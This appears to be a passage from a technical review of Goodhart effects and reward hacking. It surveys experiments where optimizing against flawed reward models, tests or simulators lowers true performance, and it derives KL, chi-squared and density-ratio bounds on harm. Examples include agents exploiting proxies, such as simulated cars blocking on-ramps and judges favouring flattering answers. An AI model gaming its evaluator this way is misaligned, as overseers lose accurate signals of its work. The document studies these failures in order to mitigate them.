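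The growth laws depend on how common large errors are among the top-scoring candidates, and on whether those errors go with low value. It is easy to estimate how often plans pass, but much harder to measure how many of the passing plans are harmful, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose one plan in 100,000 has a glitch. A test on 10,000 typical plans will contain no glitched plan 90 percent of the time, while a search over a million will almost always choose one. If a test finds no flaw in n independent draws, we can be 95 percent confident only that the flaw's base rate is below about 3/n. Even 30,000 clean results are consistent with a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which the best of 10,000 candidates is flawed 63 percent of the time. The test must also be able to detect flaws that the evaluator misses.

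Kwa and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the tails, using two reward models for language. They scored 30,000 random strings of text fragments with each model and used the larger model to score 16,000 passages written by a language model. The larger model's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that could have indicated a heavy tail. The other two sets of scores looked roughly normal.

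Since random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also used the larger reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring text. They found no extreme outlier. The best text scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But the search could cover only a tiny part of all possible texts, and the researchers could not rule out much higher scores among the rest.

A computer model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its error has a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, it matters whether the errors behave like heavy-tailed ones as far up the ranking as the search will reach. A test that covers the top thousandth of candidates can't establish this for a search that reaches the top billionth.

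Light-tailed scores are also weak evidence that selection is safe. They usually mean that the errors are light-tailed too, but they don't show whether the errors are independent of true value. If both conditions held, more optimization should keep improving true value, but Gao and colleagues found that it eventually made language models worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are linked, perhaps because text that exploits a reward model's errors also has features that people dislike. Developers need the true values of the highest-scoring candidates to detect such a link, and typical samples contain very few of those candidates.

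## Experiments on search against imperfect evaluators

The true values of top-scoring candidates are usually hard to obtain, so researchers who study overoptimization use two evaluators. The system optimizes against a flawed one that is easy to run, and the researchers score its choice with another that they treat as correct, such as a larger model, a longer set of tests, an answer key or an undisturbed simulator. They then increase the amount of search and check whether the two scores diverge.

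### Reward models for language

Later experiments followed a design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

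The gold score first rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gain in gold score over the original model followed

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d).

Roughly, α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, so it can't hold for very small amounts of training.

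Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 100 candidates (3.6 nats), the gain would disappear at 14.5 nats, which takes about 5 million candidates. A developer who used 1,000 candidates would lose only 8 percent of the peak gain. The gain falls much more gradually here than in the warehouse, where a single rare flaw outranks everything else.

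Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. The researchers tested only two sizes of language model, and size mattered less than they expected. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

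The gold model is the same kind of network as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors, which the experiment would not detect. It also leaves out the gap between labels and intentions that arises because human judges prefer answers that merely look good. Gao and colleagues note that their language models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and they advise caution in applying the formulas to systems that could.

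### How much optimization the data can support

A developer who trains a reward model on more comparisons should be able to optimize harder against it, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much harder. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. It extends their limit on what M comparisons can support, which an earlier section derived, to systems whose choices may lie at most K nats from the base distribution. No method can then gain more than

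σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

on average, where σ and p mean what they did before: the standard deviation of the true values, and the chance that a response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The part with K rests on an inequality that the next section explains. The limit is roughly proportional to √min{log M, K}, so the smaller of the two quantities decides. If K is smaller, the comparisons contain information that the system isn't allowed to use. If log M is smaller, more optimization has nothing left to exploit except the evaluator's errors.

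They also show how to come close to the limit. With 10,000 comparisons, people can rank 141 responses completely by comparing every pair. For a new prompt, the system picks the best of about e^K responses drawn at random from the ranked ones that could answer it, or the best of all of them if there are fewer. Its choice is then at most K nats from a random draw. With p fixed and plenty of data, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit, even if the labels are noisy.

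In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the number of candidates N should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons M. If p is 1 percent and K is set equal to log(pM), 10,000 comparisons support about 270 candidates and 100,000 support about 2,700. This rule helps a developer adjust the limit as data accumulate, but it is less help in setting the initial limit, because p is an idealized quantity with no obvious way to measure it.

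The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Its construction uses a proxy that equals the best possible estimate of each response's value given the comparisons, and optimizing harder against such a proxy can't lower the expected true value. This guarantee doesn't hold for real reward models on responses unlike their training data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the resulting 300 pairs per prompt. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had all 300,000. For each trained proxy, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any N.

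They then fitted curves to the ten peaks for each type of proxy. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80 percent for a curve in √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M. The evidence against the last two is strong, since gains clearly grow very slowly with data.

The evidence for the square root is weaker, because a curve in plain log M accounted for 99.0 percent of the variation. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, and a square root looks almost straight over that range. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favored the square root for the two larger proxies but did not clearly favor either curve for the smallest. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the square-root curve accounted for 94.7 to 96.3 percent of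 the variation. The range of 97 to 99 percent in the paper's abstract fits only the noise-free results.

The fits concern the height of the peak and don't test whether the best N grows in proportion to M, as the budget rule requires. The experiments also used no human labels. The researchers did not train the language model further but approximated the effect of doing so by exponential tilting, with similar results.

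### Answers that someone can check

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to pick among a 3-billion-parameter language model's answers to questions with known solutions. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent when the reward model picked from 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

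Their remedy is to penalize unusual answers. A small network learns to imitate the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. It imitates badly on answers unlike those, and the system subtracts the imitation error from the reward model's score. With the penalty, accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent with 512 candidates. On the hard reasoning questions, the system did best when it ignored the reward model's score and chose the least unusual answer. That gave 22.1 percent with 512 candidates, against 11.0 percent for score and penalty combined. Since using the score made the choice worse even with the penalty, the reward model is a poor guide for those questions, and changing the amount of search would not fix that.

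Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that write programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the tests from two standard collections of programming tasks as the evaluator, and much longer hidden sets of tests for the same tasks to determine whether a program was correct. A program that passes the short set and fails the long one is a false positive. With unlimited attempts, a system's accuracy equals the share of passing programs that are correct, so false positives limit its accuracy no matter how much computing it uses.

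Weaker language models had lower maximum success rates, because a larger share of their programs that passed the tests were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several could not match the success rate of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would help more than any rule about the number of attempts.

As an earlier section showed, the number of attempts doesn't change the chance that an accepted program is wrong for any one task, but it does change which tasks get an accepted program. Tasks that are easy for a model get one within a few attempts. Harder tasks get one later, and their accepted programs are more often false positives. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty of up to eight points for a false positive. The best limit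 on attempts was often below ten, even though the score didn't penalize extra attempts. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best limit was zero.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic grading measured higher accuracy than human checking of the solutions, and that the gap persisted at every number of candidates tested. False positives were more frequent on harder problems.

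### Robots that plan with learned rewards

Planning for a robot differs from answering a question because the robot chooses again every fraction of a second, and each choice affects the situations it meets later. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested a planner on simulated robots. At each step, the planner starts from the plan of a policy trained to imitate recorded behavior, draws 256 variations, and scores each with a reward model learned from the preferences of people or a program. It then averages the variations, using exponential tilting to give higher-scoring ones more weight, and carries out the first action of the average. A larger value of the tilting parameter, β, means a harder search. The planner predicts movements with the true simulator, so any error in its choices came from the reward model.

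One task was to open a drawer. The imitation policy succeeded in all ten runs, with a return (total true reward) of 898. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of video clips, and a reward model trained on those labels agreed with 97 percent of the labels held back for testing. With hard search against this model, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the return fell 76 percent, to 216. A planner that used the true reward reached a return of 1,090 with the same search.

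The labels were almost all correct, but the researcher had marked 55 pairs as too close to call. When a program put those 55 in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in six runs out of ten. The planner chooses among similar variations, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hard to make.

Bakshi and Bose found that the true return in each task lay close to a curve of the form ad − bd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and uniform weights over its 256 variations. Gao and colleagues found the same formula for best-of-N in language models. The starting slope a was negative for the drawer task, where any search lowered the return, and positive for two walking robots, whose return rose and then fell as search got harder. In the window-opening task, harder search kept helping, and the return rose from 295 without search to between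 375 and 392.

The starting slope depends on how well the reward model ranks the planner's own variations, and the usual accuracy tests don't measure that. A drawer model trained on 500 pairs agreed with 88 percent of test labels, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the variations. The model for one of the walking robots showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.08 on the recorded data and 0.66 on the variations.

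The researchers tested two remedies. First, they spent half of a 500-label budget on episodes that the planner had produced, and the return for the drawer task under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Gao and colleagues had calculated that collecting fresh labels during training should reduce overoptimization, but they did not test it. Second, the researchers ranked 100 pairs of the planner's variations by true return, compared this with the reward model's ranking, and limited how hard the planner searched based on how well the two agreed. This kept 86 to 94 percent of the imitation policy's return on the drawer task and one other task. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the 100 pairs, the check missed the errors that person shared with the reward model, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs.

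The same paper also tests plain best-of-N, choosing among noisy copies of the imitation policy's action. With an evaluator trained on 500 pairs, choosing the best of 16 or more was worse than taking a single noisy action. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-N was better at every N tested.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

Learned evaluators have errors that nobody has mapped, so Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, put known errors into a simulator. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements, proposes N short sequences of actions. The evaluator runs each sequence in a copy of the MuJoCo physics simulator and adds a score for safety to a score for progress. The arm then carries out the highest-scoring sequence in the original simulator, which serves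 as the real world.

The copy either misplaces objects, with random errors of about 10 centimeters, or makes the arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The researchers tried N from 1 to 75 on 60 cases, with ten episodes for each case. The cases involve moving objects without touching obstacles or simulated human hands. An episode counts as a safe completion if the arm finishes the task without breaking any rule.

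Averaged over all cases and faults, more search helped slightly. Safe completions rose from 43.8 percent with one candidate to 47.0 percent with 75, and the share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent. With a faultless evaluator and 75 candidates, safe completions were 49.8 percent and the share of episodes with a violation was 4.5 percent. The faults therefore removed about half of the possible gain in safe completions and four fifths of the possible reduction in violations. The estimate for safe completions is less certain, because a rate measured over 600 episodes can be off by three points by chance.

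In some groups of cases, the gains from considering more candidates reversed. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completions on the hardest tasks near human hands fell from 82 percent at 30 candidates to 70 percent at 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. The fall in safe completions persisted with 18 episodes per case, while the rate with the faultless evaluator stayed above 80 percent. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from four episodes in ten with five candidates to eight in ten with 50.

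These reversals show that the problem can occur, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. Khattar and colleagues state that they chose the groups after seeing the results. Some curves fell and then recovered, and the result for each task is based on ten episodes. In the tasks near human hands, the predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates, so those tasks don't show the usual sign of exploitation, in which the predicted score rises while the true score falls.

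Counts of individual decisions give steadier evidence. An arm can make an unsafe movement because the evaluator predicts the violation but progress outweighs it, which could happen even with a perfect simulator, or because the evaluator predicts no violation. In 40 of the cases, the researchers counted the unsafe choices that the evaluator had predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, this count rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

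For errors in object positions, they applied a strict rule to saved decisions, discarding every candidate with a predicted violation. Wrongly trusted choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with fifteen times as many. Part of that rise may have another cause, since the count at five candidates leaves out 268 decisions where no candidate looked safe. No filter that uses only the evaluator's predictions can remove wrongly trusted choices. Fifteen times as many candidates made these choices between 1.7 and 3 times as common, far below the fifteenfold rise expected if each candidate added the same small risk.

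The researchers then tried to reduce the damage at 75 candidates. One method, soft selection, applies exponential tilting to the candidates instead of always taking the top scorer. The table gives the share of safe completions and, after the slash, the share of episodes with a violation.

| Evaluator | Always the top scorer | Soft selection, best of the settings highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% (β = 2) |
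| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% (β = 16) |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% (β = 8) |
| No fault | 49.8% / 4.5% | not reported |

The best β depended on the fault, and the researchers picked it using the same cases they report, so a developer who had to choose β in advance might gain less. Two of the soft results have more safe completions than the faultless evaluator. Chance may explain part of that, and so may the score, which covers only five steps ahead and can be wrong about a plan even if its physics is right. At β = 16, a candidate whose score beats another's by a quarter of the typical spread is still 55 times as likely to be picked, so this setting mostly randomizes among candidates with nearly equal scores.

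They also refitted the weights on safety and progress for each fault. For the hardest tasks near human hands, this removed the reversal, and safe completions rose from 80 to 86 percent as the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75. Across all held-out test cases, refitting helped slightly when the simulated arm was too strong but did harm when it was too weak, lowering safe completions from 54.2 to 48.8 percent and raising violations from 3.2 to 5.1 percent. With errors in object positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5 to 9.2 percent even though the researchers had fitted the weights on the same cases.

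### When the laboratory supplies the truth

All of these experiments use a program or an answer key as the ground truth, so researchers can check thousands of winners and compare a faulty evaluator with one they treat as perfect. But they can find only the errors on which the two evaluators disagree. If the longer set of tests misses a bug, or the undisturbed simulator misjudges how a real banana slides, the measured damage is too small. The results from simulated robots and small reward models are also a poor guide to how large the damage would be elsewhere, because the peak moved from task to task even within one paper.

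In drug discovery, a docking program predicts how well a molecule would fit a protein, and chemists check the predictions by making and testing some of the highest scorers. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) compared a library of 3 million in-stock molecules with libraries of more than a billion that suppliers could make to order. According to the review *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods*, docking scores improve with the logarithm of the library's size, and larger libraries are more likely to contain artifacts, which are molecules that score well because of weaknesses in the program.

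Larger libraries have so far done better in laboratory tests. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, researchers searched libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules for ones that bind to the same receptor. The larger search found more potent molecules and had a higher success rate among the top-scoring ones. The comparison is uneven, since the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other side-by-side comparisons with similar results.

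This is strong selection compared with the other experiments. Chemists usually consider only the top 0.01 or 0.001 percent of a library, which corresponds to a density ratio of 10,000 to 100,000. But Lyu and colleagues found that the bias toward molecules resembling those in living things was 19,000 times weaker in the larger, made-to-order libraries, so the number of candidates alone can't explain the improvement. Chemists also test many high scorers instead of relying on the single best, and each artifact wastes one synthesis and test.

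## Bounding risk relative to a trusted distribution

Most developers, unlike the researchers in those experiments, have no second evaluator with which to detect when more search begins to do harm. But if harm is rare under the base distribution and selection stays close to that distribution, a developer can calculate an upper limit on the harm without knowing where the evaluator's errors are. The usefulness of that limit depends on how closeness is measured.

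### When no candidate becomes much likelier

Let P be the base distribution and Q the distribution after selection, as before, and suppose that no candidate becomes more than m times likelier, so that Q(x) ≤ m·P(x). Let h(x) be the harm that candidate x does, and suppose that it is never negative. Each term in the sum for expected harm then grows at most m-fold, so

Σ Q(x)·h(x) ≤ m · Σ P(x)·h(x).

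Picking the best of m samples from the trusted distribution multiplies expected harm by at most m. In the warehouse, a random route costs 5 dollars a trip on average, so a planner that takes the best of ten routes loses at most 50 dollars a trip on average. Its average loss is 49.78 dollars, close to the bound, because it ranks the route through the pallet above all the others. With a thousand routes the bound is 5,000 dollars, the full cost of a crash, so it is no longer useful to the developer.

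The proof makes no assumption about the evaluator, so the bound holds even if an adversary wrote the scoring rule. It also covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, but it requires harm to be non-negative. Suppose half of a trader's usual trades gain 100 dollars and half lose 100, so the average loss is zero. A rule that makes the losing trades twice as likely loses 100 dollars every time, but doubling the average loss would give a bound of zero. A developer therefore has to count losses separately from gains. The bound also applies only to a single choice. Over a series of choices the ratios multiply, as a later section explains.

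### Bounds from chi-squared and KL divergence

Limits on average divergence give different bounds. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of h under the base distribution. Since P and Q both add up to one, the change in the expected value of h is

Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · (h(x) − μ).

When the distribution changes from P to Q, the expected value of h changes by the sum over x of (Q(x) − P(x))(h(x) − μ), where μ is the mean of h under P. Each term is the product of √P(x)·(Q(x)/P(x) − 1) and √P(x)·(h(x) − μ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Those sums are the chi-squared divergence χ² of Q from P and the variance σ² of h under P, so the expected value changes by at most σ√χ².

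The KL bound starts from an inequality that holds for any function f:

average of f under Q ≤ KL + log(average of exp(f) under P).

The average of exp(f) under P is at least the average of exp(f − log(Q/P)) under Q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the second average is at least the average of f − log(Q/P) under Q, which equals the average of f under Q minus KL(Q‖P).

Aouad and colleagues apply this to rewards, with f = t(h − μ) for a positive number t. If h follows a bell curve under the base distribution, the average of exp(f) is exp(t²σ²/2). For a KL divergence of K, dividing by t gives

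change in expected value ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Applying the same argument to −h limits how far the expected value can fall. Exponentially tilting a normal distribution reaches this limit exactly.

The bound holds for any quantity h whose average of exp(t(h − μ)) is no larger than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any quantity that stays within a range of width R qualifies with σ = R/2. For exponential tails, the same method gives a weaker bound, σ(√(2K) + K). For heavy tails, the average of exp(t(h − μ)) is infinite and there is no bound.

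### A one-in-a-billion catastrophe

Suppose that one candidate in a billion causes a catastrophe and that a developer limits the KL divergence to 5 nats, about the divergence of best-of-400. If a system raises the probability of the catastrophe from p to q and scales everything else down in proportion, its KL divergence is

q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion under the trusted distribution. A system whose KL divergence from that distribution is limited to 5 nats can still cause the catastrophe about 27 percent of the time. The KL bound on the change in an expected value is σ√(2·KL). Whether the catastrophe happens is a quantity between 0 and 1, so σ is one half, and the bound allows its probability to rise by up to 1.58. This is correct but useless, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

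| Limit | Bound on expected harm | What the developer must know about harm under the base | Highest chance of the one-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most e⁵ (148) | 148 × mean | Mean | 1.5 in 10 million |
| Chi-squared at most e⁵ − 1 (147) | mean + 12.1σ | Mean and standard deviation | 1 in 2,600 |
| KL at most 5 nats | mean + 3.16σ | Mean and how quickly the tail falls off | 27 percent |

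Any system that meets the density-ratio limit also meets a corresponding chi-squared limit, and any system that meets the chi-squared limit also meets a corresponding KL limit.

If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance under the trusted distribution, making it certain would take a KL divergence of log(1,000,000,000), or about 20.7 nats. Because KL divergence is an average over the system's choices, causing the catastrophe about a quarter of the time takes only about a quarter as much. The system makes its other choices in nearly the usual proportions, which adds almost nothing to the average. A limit on the density ratio applies to every candidate separately, so ordinary behavior the rest of the time can't offset one extreme ratio.

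Making the base distribution safer helps little under a KL limit. With a limit of about 5 nats, a system could still cause a catastrophe 20 percent of the time even if its base probability were one in a trillion. To keep an event with a base probability of one in a billion below 1 percent, the developer would have to limit the divergence to 0.15 nats, which is less than the divergence from picking the better of two random draws from the base distribution.

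These figures describe the worst system that meets each limit. A developer who knows how the system selects its outputs can often give a tighter bound. Best-of-400 has a KL divergence of 5 nats, but it can't raise the chance of the catastrophe above 4 in 10 million. Training a model gives no such guarantee, so developers usually limit it with a KL penalty.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

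When developers train a language model against a reward model, they commonly subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, examines whether this penalty protects against errors in the reward model. Its main theorem is that if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the original model's distribution and have a finite average, then for any target score, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some distribution stays within the limit and has an average score above the target.

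The proof constructs the distribution by picking a high threshold t and raising the chance of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by roughly c or more, since an extra c/t of the probability now lies above t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/T), where T is the base probability of a score above t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain in average score remains.

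Suppose the chance of a score above t under the trusted distribution is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, which makes the average score 1.5. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent adds about 15 to the average, and the KL divergence from the trusted distribution is 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores followed a bell curve, raising the chance of a one-in-a-billion high score to 1 percent would again give a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, but it would add only 0.06 standard deviations to the average.

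The theorem doesn't require value and error to be independent. It extends to language models that generate text piece by piece, because each choice just adds to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

If true values follow a bell curve, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can change their average by at most 0.024 standard deviations, so the outputs are about as good as before even though the proxy score has risen tenfold. They could be much worse only if the true values included a rare, very bad outcome, as in the one-in-a-billion example.

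Kwa and colleagues prove a more favorable result for light tails. If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then the best policy's average value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The best policy under a KL penalty is an exponential tilt of the base, which weights each outcome by exp(β(value + error)), where β rises as the penalty weakens. This weight is the product of exp(β × value) and exp(β × error), so when value and error are independent, the policy tilts value as strongly as it would if there were no error. The theorem assumes that a best policy exists for every penalty, which requires tails thinner than exponential.

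The main theorem shows that the useless policies exist, but it doesn't show whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, the score and the divergence will probably both keep growing, which leaves room for value to grow too. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed target. A model can then raise its score only by making its exploits more extreme, and it has to reduce divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting less often or by giving worse ordinary answers. Using a toy model rather than a proof, they argue that once the score is large, giving worse answers sacrifices less score than exploiting less often.

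A bounded reward rules out this failure but can create another. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If the developer cuts off extreme rewards, the agent has no incentive to limit losses beyond the cutoff.

In their test of a real reward model, a KL penalty worked. The highest-scoring text their search found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher. The penalty is strong here because the text is far less likely than one in a billion. A large family of similar texts could be much more likely in total, so the penalty for producing texts from that family could be weaker.

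### Correlated proxies

A limit on each decision may not limit where a series of decisions leads. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that favors cheap treatment. A controller that gives slightly less insulin than the base controller at each moment makes nearly the same choices, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare two policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps.

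In their definition, a proxy reward is r-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive in the usual way. Training on average speed produced self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving freely but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

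Their theorem applies the chi-squared bound to the visits. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)).

The proof scales both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. This difference has mean zero and variance 1 − r², so by the chi-squared bound its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out reward hacking. The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

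Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. For a proxy gain g, it is r·g − √((1 − r²)·(χ² − g²)). This gives 0.8 and −0.24 in the same two examples, so the original theorem's bound was lower than necessary in the first.

Neither formula guarantees an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy beats the base on both rewards, but their lower bound is not above zero for any policy. They also prove that penalizing differences between action choices, using KL or a wide family of other divergences, can't guarantee an improvement, because for any such penalty some environment contains a policy that raises the penalized score and lowers the true reward.

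They then trained policies in five environments with several kinds of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
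| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the base. The benefit of penalizing visits instead of actions was clearest in the insulin task, where penalizing actions gave no improvement over the base and penalizing visits gave most of the possible improvement. Using chi-squared instead of KL helped less consistently. A KL penalty on visits did nearly as well as chi-squared for insulin (−48.9) but much worse for tomatoes (6.86). In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the situations visited, ignoring the actions, did best (−10.24). For the chatbot, which gives one answer to one prompt, penalizing visits and penalizing actions are equivalent, and the gap between KL and chi-squared is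 smaller than the spread among the KL runs.

The results are probably optimistic because, for each kind of penalty, the table reports the strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer with only a proxy could not identify that strength. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty left most of the possible gain unrealized.

### Whether the base is rarely harmful

All of these bounds start from the harm that the base distribution does, so using them requires good reason to think that harm is low. The base may do little harm because it is incompetent, like the untrained robot in an earlier section. Marklund and colleagues give another example, a coding agent for an energy grid, which would need considerable skill just to get a code change accepted. But an incompetent base contains very few useful plans, and it takes an enormous multiplier to make one of them likely.

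A base distribution of actions by skilled people, or by a capable model, contains more useful plans, but trust in it has to rest on its past behavior. That behavior may not carry over to new tasks or to inputs chosen by an adversary. Human plans may also be safe because the people carrying them out stop when something goes wrong, and a system that copies only the first steps loses that protection. Training a model to score well with the evaluator can make its outputs less trustworthy even before any selection, as a later section describes.

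These are reasons to choose the base carefully, but the bounds don't require a harmless one. If the multiplier is 1,000 and the developer will accept a 1 percent chance of harm, the base's probability of harm has to be below one in 100,000. By the rule in an earlier section, about 300,000 independent trials of the base without harm would support that with 95 percent confidence. This is practical if each trial takes few resources and any harm is easy to recognize.

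### Whether its tail is known

The density-ratio bound needs only the average harm under the base, but even that can depend on events too rare to appear in testing. The chi-squared bound needs the standard deviation, which is more sensitive to such events. If one candidate in a billion does a billion dollars of damage and the rest do none, the average loss is 1 dollar and the standard deviation is about 32,000 dollars. Testing a million candidates would almost certainly give estimates of zero for both.

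The same problem affects checks of the evaluator. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that overrates a rare class of bad outputs. Suppose one output in a thousand is bad, and the judge scores bad outputs a point higher than good ones when they are actually worth a point less. On samples from the base, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. After exponential tilting with β = 10, about 96 percent of outputs are bad.

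Having experts label more samples from the base is a slow remedy. If there are a thousand different bad outputs and each label corrects the judge only on the output labeled, their theorem implies that 1.8 million labels still leave at least a fifth of the tilted model's outputs bad, with 95 percent confidence. A real judge might generalize from its corrections and need fewer labels.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labeling outputs that optimization might favor. They weight each output by its highest probability under any model that could result from optimizing a plausible reward, and sample in proportion to these weights. In the example, about 20,000 labels are then enough. They justify the method with a density-ratio bound. The loss from optimizing the corrected judge is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labeled distribution, and the largest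 density ratio between any model that optimization might produce and that distribution. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, whereas correcting it with samples from the base model did not. The method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the judge's score, which they admit a developer usually can't verify.

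### Whether anyone can measure the divergence

When a language model writes a single answer, a developer can compute the probability of any text under both the original and the trained model, and can estimate the KL divergence by averaging over a sample of answers. The largest density ratio is much harder to estimate, because the text with the largest ratio may never appear in the sample.

For policies that act over many steps, even the average is hard to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish situations the new policy visits from those the base policy visits, and derive the density ratios from its output. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so policies still reached situations the base policy never visits. More training reduced those visits considerably. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, the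 discriminator detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones. The part of their error bound that depends on sample size shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so making that part ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many samples.

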